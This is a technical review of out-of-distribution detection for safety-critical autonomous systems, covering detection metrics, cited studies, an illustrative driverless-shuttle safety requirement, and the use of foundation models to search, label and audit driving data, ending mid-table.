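# Foundation models as out-of-distribution detectors in safety-critical autonomous systems

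## What out-of-distribution detection is and where foundation models come in

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing when an input to a machine-learning system is unlike the data its builders used to train and test it. This is necessary because a neural network returns an answer for any input, often with high confidence, even when nothing in its training data resembled that input. A wrong answer does little harm in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it can cause an injury in an autonomous system, meaning a car, aircraft, ship or robot that acts with little or no human supervision.

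An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it is unlike the data covered by a stated reference, such as a training set, and *in-distribution* otherwise. For example, a car that steers by camera might use a perception network trained and tested on photographs of European streets in clear weather. If the car drives into fog, everything in view still belongs to one of the network's classes (road, kerb, cyclist), but the contrast is low and the edges are soft. If a sofa is lying in the lane on a clear day, the picture is sharp, but the sofa fits none of the classes. Both inputs are OOD relative to the training photographs. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition similar to this case. In its main track, networks trained only on Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes, were tested on real fog, night, rain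 and snow, and on objects that drivers rarely meet on a road.

The fog is an example of *covariate shift*, in which the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same. If x is an image and y its correct label, the distribution p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not, since a cyclist in fog is still a cyclist. In their review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) trace such shifts to faulty sensors, weather worse than the designers anticipated, unbalanced data collection, and use in the wrong place, such as driving a car designed for American roads in Britain. The sofa is an example of *semantic shift*, a change in what is present in the scene. Hodge and colleagues also use this term when people redefine an existing label, so that p(y|x) changes while the images stay the same.

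The two shifts call for different detectors. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a network that finds runways in landing images. It computes four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and flags the image if any of them falls outside its usual range in training. Fog changes properties like these, but a sofa in good light would leave all four nearly unchanged. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that detecting semantic shift requires methods that can interpret what an image contains.

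### Three things an input can fall outside

The training photographs are only one possible reference. Hodge and colleagues draw the alternatives as nested regions. The outermost region holds everything the system could meet. The next is the *operational design domain* (ODD), the specified conditions of place, weather, speed and road users in which the system is meant to work. The third is the part of the ODD that the trained model covers, which contains areas where the model is still wrong.

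Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, so the car's safety claims don't cover it. A rare sign is inside the ODD but appears in too few training images for the model to learn it. A third sign falls into one of the holes because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score, and the network happened not to learn that sign with those settings.

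Whether the foggy image is OOD therefore depends on the car's specification as well as the image itself. If the specification covers only clear weather, the image lies outside the ODD and the car should not be driving itself. If the specification includes fog but nobody collected foggy photographs, the image lies inside the ODD but outside the training data. It may still fall within the region where the network performs well, in which case an alarm causes a needless stop.

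Dario and colleagues assign a monitor to each of the same three references: ODD monitoring, OOD monitoring, and "out-of-model-scope" monitoring for inputs on which the model errs. They too draw the training data inside the ODD, though they acknowledge doing so for clarity. Of the 12,212 synthetic training images in a runway dataset, only 7,868 (about 64%) matched the approach positions and angles they had specified. A network can also handle some unfamiliar images and fail on some familiar ones, so the inputs it handles correctly neither include all the familiar ones nor are limited to them.

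A monitor for one reference can miss departures from the others. The ODD monitor in the runway study uses the aircraft's position and attitude, so it could not detect the artificial fog and blur that the researchers added to the images, which left those readings unchanged.

Hodge and colleagues warn against treating "OOD" and "unsafe" as synonyms, a related mistake that is common in the literature. They cite a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is OOD relative to its training images but does not affect whether the robot hits anything.

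### Filters and wrappers

A detector can be part of the network it monitors, which Hodge and colleagues call a *filter*, or separate from it, which they call a *wrapper*. The simplest filter uses the network's own confidence. A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and the filter raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. This takes little extra computation because the network already produces these probabilities. However, the filter's performance depends on the network's, so if the network confidently classifies the sofa as a parked car, the filter raises no alarm.

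A wrapper is a second algorithm that makes a separate assessment from the model's, and engineers can tailor it to the task and even to the model's weaknesses. It needs extra computing time, which matters on a moving vehicle. Hodge and colleagues add that wrappers are often specific to the model they surround, and that designers must balance the combined accuracy of model and wrapper against properties such as speed.

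Dario and colleagues object to filters for a different reason. When an alarm comes from a network's internal signals, nobody can tell whether the input was strange or the network misread an ordinary one. They would reserve the term "OOD monitor" for detectors that examine only the input, so most published methods would no longer qualify. The cause of an alarm doesn't matter when a car has to brake, but its engineers need to know it because strange inputs call for new data, while misread ordinary ones call for a better model.

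### AUROC and FPR95 on ten images

Most detectors give each image a strangeness score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A *missed detection* is an OOD input that the detector accepts, and a *false alarm* is an in-distribution input that it flags. Suppose a detector scores ten images as follows.

| Images | Strangeness scores |
|---|---|
| Five clear streets (in-distribution) | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
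| Five scenes with fog or a strange object (OOD) | 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as stranger than a random in-distribution one. The five OOD and five in-distribution inputs here form 25 pairs, and the detector ranks 23 of them correctly. In the other two, it scores the clear street (0.60) above the OOD scenes at 0.40 and 0.55. Its AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

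FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five clear streets, accepting 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must be at least 0.60. The detector then wrongly accepts two of the five dangerous OOD scenes, so its FPR95 is 40% despite a respectable AUROC.

Real detectors show the same gap. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested a well-known detector on a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object in small photographs. With images of house numbers as the OOD set, AUROC was 89.9%, but the detector missed 50.9% of the house numbers at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. At the same threshold it missed only 4.3% of a different OOD set, so the result depends on the pairing of datasets as much as on the detector.

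Papers define the false positive rate (FPR) in two ways. The definition above treats in-distribution images as the positive class, so it measures the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses. Other papers treat OOD inputs as the positive class. They set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and measure the share of in-distribution inputs that are wrongly flagged. In the toy example, that means catching all five OOD scenes with a threshold just under 0.40, which also flags one clear street in five. The same detector therefore has an FPR of 40% under the first definition and 20% under the second. AUROC is the same under both.

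Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two versions of the metric without saying so (*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*). The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines the metric as the share of OOD samples accepted, but then describes it as a tendency to raise false alarms, which is the opposite error. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats in-distribution samples as the positive class, while the BRAVO competition treats OOD samples as positive. Anyone comparing two published figures first has to check which class each one treats as positive.

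### Why a broadly pretrained model might help

A *foundation model* is a model pretrained on very large, varied data and reused for many tasks. DINOv2 is an image encoder trained on a large image collection without human labels. CLIP is a *vision-language model*, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Both kinds of model turn an image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that lies close to the embeddings of similar inputs. A detector can store the embeddings of many images of clear streets and use a new image's distance from them as its strangeness score.

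The argument for broad pretraining is that it gives a model reason to learn more distinctions. A network trained only to tell street classes apart has no need to encode the difference between a sofa and a parked car, and may represent them similarly because both are boxy. Hodge and colleagues call this mismatch the feature gap, where two things differ greatly in meaning but hardly at all in the features an algorithm has learned. A model whose pretraining data included furniture, livestock and smoke is more likely to have learned what sets them apart. Multimodal chat models, which answer questions about an image, may also add general knowledge. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a paper on autonomous ships, points to promising robotics work that uses such knowledge in scenes that would otherwise need human judgement.

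Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) tested the value of broad pretraining fairly directly in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*. They took two networks of the same small size, one pretrained as DINOv2 and the other on ImageNet-1K, a much narrower image collection. They added the same simple output layer to each and trained both further on Cityscapes. They treated low confidence as the sign of a strange pixel, which makes these detectors filters. The DINOv2 network detected unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 86.5% for the ImageNet network. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the strange pixels, the DINOv2 network wrongly flagged 20.2% of the ordinary ones, while the ImageNet network wrongly flagged 38.6%.

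That is a large gain, but breadth may not be the whole cause, because DINOv2 also learned without labels while the other network used them. Scale helped only up to a point, and the largest DINOv2 model detected strange objects slightly less well than the next size down. Surprisingly, Vu and colleagues also report that entrants free to train on seven driving datasets did no better than those confined to Cityscapes. Variety in pretraining seems to have helped in a way that variety in labelled driving data did not.

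The breadth of pretraining data also makes OOD harder to define. If a model was pretrained on thousands of sofas, a sofa is hardly unlike that model's own data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers working with CLIP have responded by defining as OOD anything that belongs to none of the class names the user supplies. This is in effect a fourth reference, and it covers only semantic shift. The foggy cyclist still matches the word "cyclist", so a detector could satisfy this definition perfectly and never react to fog. Pretraining also doesn't cover everything, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, describes even the largest models as "fundamentally bounded by their training data" and still liable to make confident mistakes on rare cases.

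### The lifecycle, and how far assurance has come

Detection is useful well before a vehicle moves, and Hodge and colleagues organize their review by the stages of building an autonomous system. During *specification*, engineers fix the ODD, derive safety requirements for each learned component and set measurable targets for the detector. During *data management*, they assemble separate sets for training and verification, and use detectors to help find images that do not belong and conditions with too few examples. During *model learning*, developers produce successive versions of the network and look for the regions where each is unreliable. Independent testers then carry out *verification*, and if the network fails, the team collects more data or revises the requirements. During *operation*, the detector checks live inputs, and an alarm may prompt a human to intervene, trigger a fallback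 such as slowing or stopping, or eventually lead to retraining. Evidence from these stages feeds the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

The review covers road vehicles, drones, ships and robots, and sorts published techniques by stage, by purpose, by whether they are filters or wrappers, and by type of learning. It reports no experiments of its own and describes no search protocol, so the number of techniques under a heading is weak evidence of how mature that approach is. Foundation models are hard to place in this scheme. The review classes them as semi-supervised because labelled training usually follows unlabelled pretraining, but it lists one CLIP-based detector that needs no further training as unsupervised.

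They call the safety assurance of foundation models "a nascent but expanding research area". They expect a detector built on such a model to adapt efficiently to new settings and to be more general than today's detectors, each of which serves a single component, such as a pedestrian detector, but they cite no measurements to support this. They also caution that pretraining may already have included the things a test presents as unknown, which is a concern for any such measurement.

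## Writing the safety requirement for a detector

A safety requirement for a detector starts from a hazard, a situation in which the system could hurt someone. For a small driverless shuttle that runs at up to 30 km/h on town streets and uses cameras to sense its surroundings, one hazard is driving into an object that its perception network has misread, such as a sofa in the lane. In the analysis that Hodge and colleagues describe, engineers trace the hazard back through the vehicle to find what each learned component contributes to it. The requirement has to state which inputs the detector must catch, how soon, how often it may miss one or raise a false alarm, and what fallback follows.

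The obvious wording, "the detector shall flag out-of-distribution inputs", can't be tested because it doesn't specify a reference distribution. It would also be a poor requirement for a shuttle, because many out-of-distribution inputs are harmless and some dangerous inputs are in-distribution.

### Strange but harmless

*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the robot under the black ceiling. A detector that reacts to any novelty would keep stopping the robot unnecessarily.

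They tested the point on a remote-control car. It learned to predict collisions from 53,018 short stretches of driving in one building, and they evaluated it on 29,138 stretches from another building with different corridors, walls and floors. They assumed that a human took over at every alarm and always prevented the crash. A more cautious alarm rule therefore prevents more crashes but lets the car drive itself less of the time, so rules can be compared only at the same share of autonomous driving.

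| Alarm rule | Crashes averted at 50% autonomy | Crashes averted at 90% autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the image | 23.6% | 7.6% |
| Predicted collision | 85.3% | 50.7% |
| Predicted collision and novelty combined | 81.3% | 7.6% |
| Several collision predictors together | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Several predictors, on "translated" images | 91.4% | 64.0% |

An alarm that sounded at random half the time would prevent roughly half the crashes, so the novelty rule did worse than chance. The strangest-looking images were, if anything, the safer ones. This was partly because the novelty score, which came from a small generative network, was weak and gave many images from the two buildings similar values. A foundation model would probably separate the buildings much better, but that wouldn't help here, because every test image came from the new building and a perfect novelty detector would have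 stopped the car all the time.

The last row is McAllister and colleagues' method. The generative network translates an unfamiliar image into several familiar-looking versions of the same scene, and the collision predictors estimate the time to collision for each version. If only the floor colour is new, the versions differ in colour and the predictions agree, but if the car faces an unknown object, the versions may show different things and the predictions vary. The car requests help when μ − βσ falls below two seconds, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted time to collision and β sets how cautious the car is. In a simulation with traffic cones, which the car had not encountered before, its uncertainty rose when a cone came into view. However, most of the gain in the table comes from predicting collisions at all, and the translation step made the results slightly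 worse at 90% autonomy.

### Familiar but wrong

The opposite mistake is to trust an input because it is familiar. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the network's output and Ω(x) the true answer. They argue that a monitor's purpose is to reject inputs outside this scope, and that OOD detection is only a proxy for this.

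To test how good a stand-in it is, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which is easy because the experimenter knows where each image came from. They used three collections of small images as in-distribution data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar images, and three contained images altered on purpose to fool the network. Testing each pairing with two network designs gave 54 scenarios. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It missed more in the other scenarios, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

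The 7% probably makes OOD detection look better than it is, because the figure depends on how many strange images the test contains. Suppose a network errs on 6% of familiar images and on every strange one. In a test with 10,000 of each, a perfect OOD detector misses only the 600 errors on familiar images, or about 6% of all 10,600 errors. If only one image in 10,000 is strange, as might be true on a road, the same detector misses about 600 of every 601 errors.

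The experiments also compared six real monitors. Their ranking depended on the measure used, so the best monitor for finding OOD images was not reliably the best for finding the network's errors. One network made errors even on its training set, misclassifying 127 of 50,000 images. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out of the examples that define "normal" for a simple monitor, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77% with no visible loss of precision.

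These experiments used small photographs of animals, vehicles and house numbers, so the percentages do not carry over to a shuttle, but the reasoning does. In one example, brightening the images cut a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, and Guérin and colleagues ask whether the brightened images are now OOD. Nothing about the images settles that question, but anyone with labels can count the network's errors.

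### What detectors measure

Guérin and colleagues object to OOD detection as a goal. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead criticize the methods, arguing in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that they don't measure whether an input is OOD. An input's distance from the training images is not the probability that it came from a different distribution, and neither is the network's uncertainty about its label.

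A network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. The dogs' embeddings fell among the cats', and a standard distance-based detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537. A network's confidence can mislead on familiar images as well as unfamiliar ones, because a photograph that contains two labelled objects makes the network unsure. Across 14 image networks, the confidence-based detectors had an average FPR95 above 60%.

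A foundation model may not solve the dog problem, even though its pretraining will have included dogs. Li and colleagues tested models up to the largest DINOv2. To estimate the best result any detector could get from a model's embeddings, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and OOD images, labeled as such, although a real detector never has those labels. On near-OOD images, which closely resemble the familiar ones, even this classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. They call the shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate more of the images.

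Actual detectors did worse still, largely because they give every feature equal weight when only a few are useful. The features that worked best for detecting one OOD set made detection of other sets worse. A broad model probably has features for sofas and ceiling colours, and the training images don't show which features matter for a shuttle. Engineers can choose the features, or check that choice, only after the requirement specifies which kinds of unusual input the detector must catch.

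The requirement also has to treat fog and sofas differently. Li and colleagues point out that under mild covariate shift, people often want the network to keep working accurately rather than trigger an alarm, and that these two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on strange images, it lost more than 10% of its accuracy on images with covariate shift. A shuttle that has to run in light fog needs a network that stays accurate in those conditions and a detector that doesn't trigger an alarm.

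### Why novelty still matters

These arguments could lead an engineer to leave novelty out of the requirement and require only that the monitor catch errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, likewise counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs come from.

Engineers can measure an error monitor only on labelled inputs they already have. The shuttle's safety evidence comes from tests inside its ODD, and Hodge and colleagues stress that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside it. The network may well be right about a scene unlike any in those tests, but engineers have no evidence that it is, and they don't know the error monitor's miss rate there either.

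The runway study by Dario and colleagues shows this happening. Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet also worked on that study, which gives OOD monitoring its own role alongside error monitoring. On 2,212 ordinary test images, the runway network was wrong on 20.2%. An error monitor based on the network's internal values and an OOD monitor that checks brightness and similar properties each caught about a fifth of those errors, but the OOD monitor wrongly rejected more than twice as many images as the error monitor. The researchers then added heavy noise, which raised the network's error rate to 81.6%. Under those conditions, the error monitor caught about one error in 17, while the OOD monitor caught all of them.

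It did so by rejecting every image, including the 18.4% that the network had got right. In heavy fog the network was still right on 70.7% of images, and the OOD monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Dario and colleagues accept this as a precaution because such conditions are rare. Novelty alarms are therefore justified as a precaution where evidence is lacking, and the right amount of caution depends on the consequences of an alarm. A black ceiling might justify a log entry for the engineers, while an unknown object in the lane justifies braking.

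### What an alarm costs

The runway figures use three measures that Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In their simplest form, all three are shares of the test inputs:

- *Safety gain* is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer.
- *Residual hazard* is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts its answer.
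- *Availability cost* is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects its answer.

With all its monitors running, the runway system had a safety gain of 9.7%, a residual hazard of 10.5% and an availability cost of 31.1%. The monitors caught just under half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that this makes availability too low for a safety-critical system.

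The general form of the measures replaces "right" and "wrong" with scores for what happens to the vehicle afterwards. Engineers must then state assumptions that usually go unstated, such as the common assumption that every misclassification is equally dangerous. Missing a pedestrian in the road, for example, is more dangerous than missing one on the pavement. The general form can also count a false alarm as a loss of safety, because it may make the vehicle brake hard in traffic. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the three measures to a monitor for driving perception.

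According to the 2022 paper, the measures hold only for one network in one operating domain, and the same monitoring method is not guaranteed to give similar results elsewhere. This matters particularly for foundation models because, although the model may be general, the evidence for a detector built on it applies only to the network and domain tested.

### An alarm budget

A false-alarm rate is more concrete as alarms per hour than as a percentage of test images. Suppose the shuttle's detector checks 10 images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, as FPR95 prescribes, it will wrongly flag the other 5%, or about 1,800 images an hour.

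Now suppose that 1 check in 10,000 is truly OOD and that the detector catches 84% of those, which corresponds to an FPR95 of 16%. An hour contains 3.6 OOD checks, and the detector flags about three of them. The probability that a flagged check is real follows from Bayes' rule:

P(OOD | flag) = (0.84 × 0.0001) / (0.84 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0017

About 1 flag in 600 is correct. Catching every OOD image would raise this only to about 1 in 500, because the false alarms come from the 9,999 ordinary checks in every 10,000. A substantial improvement therefore requires a much lower false-alarm rate. AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not account for how much rarer OOD images are than familiar ones.

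A common remedy is to act only after several flags in a row. If flags on ordinary images were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and the shuttle would have about four false alarms an hour. The rule would also improve detection, because an object stays in view for many checks. With an 84% chance of a flag at each check, a run of three would occur within the first ten checks about 98% of the time.

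But images a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a shadow that triggers one flag will usually trigger the next. Suppose a flag on an ordinary image repeats on the next image with probability c = 0.9, so that an average run of flags lasts one second. A rule that requires k flags in a row then produces 1,800 × (1 − c) × cᵏ⁻¹ false alarms an hour.

| Flags needed in a row | False alarms an hour, independent flags (c = 0.05) | False alarms an hour, one-second runs (c = 0.9) |
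|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 | 180 |
| 3 | 4 | 146 |
| 10 | fewer than one in a million hours | 70 |

When false alarms come in runs of realistic length, waiting for three flags removes only about a fifth of them. Waiting for ten removes about 60% but takes a full second, during which the shuttle travels 8 metres. Missed detections also come in runs. If the 84% means that the detector always recognises 84% of strange objects and never recognises the rest, further checks will not reduce the 16% it misses. The requirement should therefore count encounters and stops, since a rate per image is a poor measure of either.

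### A requirement in full

The following requirement covers the hazard of hitting an unknown object. The numbers here are illustrative, and a real project would take its numbers from its own hazard analysis and traffic records.

> The detector shall raise an alarm within 1.0 second when an object at least 20 cm high that belongs to none of the perception network's classes comes within 30 m of the shuttle on its planned path, while the shuttle is driving at up to 30 km/h inside its ODD. It shall do so in at least 95% of the encounters in which the shuttle would otherwise hit the object. It shall cause no more than one unnecessary stop per hour of driving inside the ODD. When the detector raises an alarm, the shuttle shall brake at 3 m/s² to a standstill and wait for a remote operator.

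The requirement covers only objects at least 20 cm tall in the planned path, because lower objects pass under this shuttle's floor and objects beside the path do not threaten it. These limits exclude strange shopfronts and the outdoor equivalents of black ceilings. Fog needs a separate requirement, based on the visibility that the ODD specifies.

The requirement allows 1.0 second to detect an object at 30 m, the distance at which the cameras show a 20 cm object clearly enough to recognise. At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels 8.3 m during that second, 2.5 m in the 0.3 seconds before the brakes engage, and 11.6 m while braking. The total is 22.4 m, which leaves a 7.6 m margin for wet roads and worn tyres.

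The requirement to detect 95% of encounters follows from the number of collisions the operator will tolerate. Suppose the limit is one collision with a strange object in 10,000 hours. If such an object is present in 1 check in 10,000 and each encounter lasts two seconds, the shuttle will have 1,800 encounters in that time. If it would drive into the object in 1 encounter in 100 without a detector, 18 of those encounters are dangerous. A detector that misses 5% of them would allow 0.9 collisions, which is within the limit. If strange objects are ten times as common as assumed, the detector may miss only 0.5%.

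The percentage applies to those 18 encounters, not to all 1,800, because whatever makes the perception network miss a sofa may make the detector miss it too, especially if the detector is a filter that uses the same features. A detector could catch 95% of all strange objects and still miss most of the ones that the shuttle would hit. Testers therefore have to stage or simulate encounters in which the network fails, and they need many of them before they can trust a measured rate of 95%.

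Suppose one in 10,000 unnecessary stops causes a passenger to fall or a car to hit the shuttle from behind. One unnecessary stop an hour would then cause one such accident in 10,000 hours, the same rate allowed for hitting an object. Passengers may well insist on fewer stops.

**Braking to a standstill** in its lane is the safer choice for the shuttle because it moves slowly. It might not be on a motorway, and a different fallback would change both the deadline and the consequences of a false alarm.

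The limit on stops is the hardest part to meet. With three flags in a row and one-second runs, a 5% false-alarm rate per check produced 146 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one an hour requires a rate of about 0.034%. The detector might catch 84% of strange images at the 5% setting but far fewer at 0.034%. A published FPR95 describes only the 5% setting, which the shuttle cannot use.

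## Using foundation models to find, label and create data

Ordinary driving produces very few of the encounters needed to test the shuttle's detector. A fleet may already have recorded some, but someone has to find them among millions of images of uneventful streets and label them. Foundation models can help with both tasks and can also generate images of things the fleet never encountered. Hodge and colleagues ask for data that are complete, relevant, accurate and balanced with respect to the ODD. Search and generation can make the data more complete, but the data's accuracy depends largely on the labels.

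### Searching recorded driving

*Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (Greer and Trivedi, 2024) looks for novel scenes without describing them in advance. It converts each image into a CLIP embedding and measures the angle between every pair of embeddings. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merges the closest images or groups until all those left are further apart than a set threshold. Any image still on its own counts as novel.

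To test this, the researchers built 12 sets of 500 images from a car's camera. The images in each set shared a property, such as daylight, and the researchers added one image that lacked it. The method left between 1 and 88 images per set on their own, with an average of 14, and these included the planted image. With images from cameras above a German motorway, the method isolated the planted image every time, whether it showed snow, fog or an accident.

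The method was better at detecting unusual objects than missing ones. It left only 3 images on their own when one scene with pedestrians was hidden among scenes without them, but 88 in the reverse case. It is therefore better suited to finding a sofa than to detecting that a road sign is missing. Some of the false positives were useful because they showed condensation, glare or debris in the car's path.

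These results are probably optimistic, because Greer and Trivedi tuned the threshold separately for each set, which requires knowing which image is the odd one out. Real hazards are also much rarer than 1 image in 500. If the method flagged 14 of every 500 images, people would have to review 280,000 images from an archive of 10 million.

Engineers who can name a hazard can search for it by text, and the model ranks every image by its similarity to the query. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets. Annotators spent eight months checking every image for 90 rare classes, at more than a minute per image. The best model that had not trained on these labels reached an average R-precision of 17.9%. For a class that appears in K images, R-precision is the share of those images that the model ranks in its top K. If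 50 images show a wheelbarrow, a model that scores 17.9% on that class puts about nine of them in its top 50.

A reviewer would find more matches by reading further down the list. The models returned images with dirty windscreens when searching for fog, and they did especially badly on rare traffic signs. Many of the objects are tiny, with a median size below 28 × 28 pixels in one category, and the best model overall compares the query with small patches of a high-resolution image. A different model was best at whole-scene conditions such as fog and snow, so engineers may need separate models for these conditions and for objects such as sofas.

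Still images also leave out movement. In *RefAV*, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025) wrote 10,000 descriptions of traffic events, such as a car accelerating while changing lanes, and tested whether software could tell which of 1,000 short recordings contained them. Matching the descriptions to CLIP embeddings of each tracked object gave a balanced accuracy of 51.1%, where chance is 50%. CLIP received a crop of one object at one moment, without its neighbours or its motion. A language model reached 71.8% by writing a small program for each description from ready-made functions such as "turning". It failed on descriptions that involved rain or darkness because no function covered them.

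*Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) objects that such programs vary from run to run and that nobody verifies them beforehand. It favours fixed rules, which let an assessor repeat the search and get the same result. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) also reports that standard CLIP embeddings often miss details such as an implied lane diversion, and combines several models instead.

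Developers mix these methods. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes using both rules and multimodal language models to search driving logs from millions of miles. One of its 11 categories covers animals and furniture on the road. *Why Braking?* (2025) starts from the vehicle's recorded signals and has a language model describe what happened.

*nuReasoning* (2026) used the multimodal model Gemini 3.1 Pro to score clips from 1 to 10, with instructions to treat an unusual object as valuable only if it clearly changes how the vehicle drives. This filters out unusual objects that don't matter for driving, but in recordings of a self-driving car it could also discard clips in which the car failed to react to a hazard.

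### The hazards a search misses

Suppose a hazard appears in 100 of 10 million images. A search ranks all the images, and people review the top 10,000. If those contain 80% of the hazard images, the reviewers find 80, while a random 10,000 would contain 0.1 on average. With the search, they find 800 times as many hazard images for the same amount of review, even though more than 99% of the images they look at don't show the hazard.

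However, the reviewers can't work out the 80% from their own results. They would have found the same 80 images whether the archive held 100 hazards or 1,000. The missed hazards are all among the 9,990,000 images that nobody looked at, so estimating their number requires looking at some of those images.

A random audit has to be very large. If 20 hazards remain, an audit of 10,000 unselected images would probably find none. That result would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3,000 remain, so the true recall could be below 3%. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 20, people would have to check about 1.4 million images, which would take more than 23,000 hours at a minute each.

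Auditors can save effort by sampling more heavily just below the cut-off, where missed hazards are more likely, and weighting the results accordingly. They can also estimate recall by running a second search that works differently. If a search for hard braking finds 40 images of the hazard, and 32 of them are among the 80 already found, that suggests the first search has a recall of about 80%. This estimate assumes that the two searches miss different things. If the embedding search misses small dark objects and drivers don't brake for them either, both searches miss them and the estimate is too high.

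Recall should be measured per encounter instead of per image, like the shuttle's requirement. If the 100 images come from five encounters, a search that finds 80 of the images may have found every image of four sofas and none of the fifth.

Embacher and colleagues criticise earlier collections of rare driving scenes because their creators selected scenes before labelling them. These collections lack the hard cases that the selection missed, which cannot be recovered once the unselected images are thrown away, and they make rare objects look more common than they are. Embacher and colleagues therefore had their annotators check everything, but the annotators worked from a list of 90 classes. The list includes office chairs but not sofas, so a sofa would have no label.

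### Automatic labelling and label errors

Automatic labelling is cheap. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an annotation service would charge $124,092 to draw boxes around the objects in four image collections. A vision-language model labelled the same images for $1.18 of computing time. The comparison leaves out the cost of checking the labels. Most of the researchers work at Voxel51, which sells software for managing such data.

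They compared the machine's boxes with human ones using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the machine's boxes that are right) and recall (the share of human-labelled objects that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best score was 0.785 on everyday web photographs but 0.499 on driving images. A model would score about 0.5 if, for example, half its boxes were wrong and it missed half the objects. Griffin and colleagues attribute the drop to the driver's viewpoint, which is unlike most of the images that the labelling models trained on. Driving images are therefore OOD inputs for the labelling models too.

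Missed objects are a particular problem for a detector, because training normally treats anything without a label as background. If a sofa in the road has no label, the detector learns to treat sofas as part of an ordinary road. Griffin and colleagues warn against accepting only high-confidence labels, since this leaves too many objects unlabelled. On driving images, their best results came from a confidence threshold of just 0.05. *Adapt, Label, Distill* (2026) keeps low-confidence detections as "uncertain" instead of immediately treating them as background.

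A few human labels help a lot. *Adapt, Label, Distill* trained its labelling model, SAM 3, on a small human-labelled set, which helped most where the model was weakest. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) trained a fast detector on machine-labelled driving images and filtered out suspect boxes individually. The detector's mean average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, was 46.6%, compared with 31.1% for a baseline detector. Adding human labels for 10% of the data raised it to 58.0%.

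Software can also look for errors in existing labels. Hodge and colleagues describe methods that compare each image's label with those of its neighbours in embedding space. An image labelled "car" among images labelled "lorry" is suspect. But a correctly labelled image of a rare vehicle may also have neighbours with different labels, so automatic deletion could remove the cases the team most needs. Their review cites a test of 20 OOD detection methods in which faulty training labels clearly reduced performance, and many methods could not separate misclassified familiar images from OOD ones. *The Label Imitation Game* (2026) prunes bad machine labels and checks the result against four human-labelled collections. Pruning can't add boxes for objects that the labelling model missed.

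The most serious problem arises when a model also labels the test set. Suppose a test contains 1,000 strange objects and the labelling model finds 900. Detector A uses the same foundation model and misses the same 100 objects. Detector B uses a different foundation model.

| Detector | Caught, of the 900 labelled | Caught, of the 100 unlabelled | Recall on machine labels | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
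| A | 880 | 0 | 97.8% | 88.0% |
| B | 870 | 85 | 96.7% | 95.5% |

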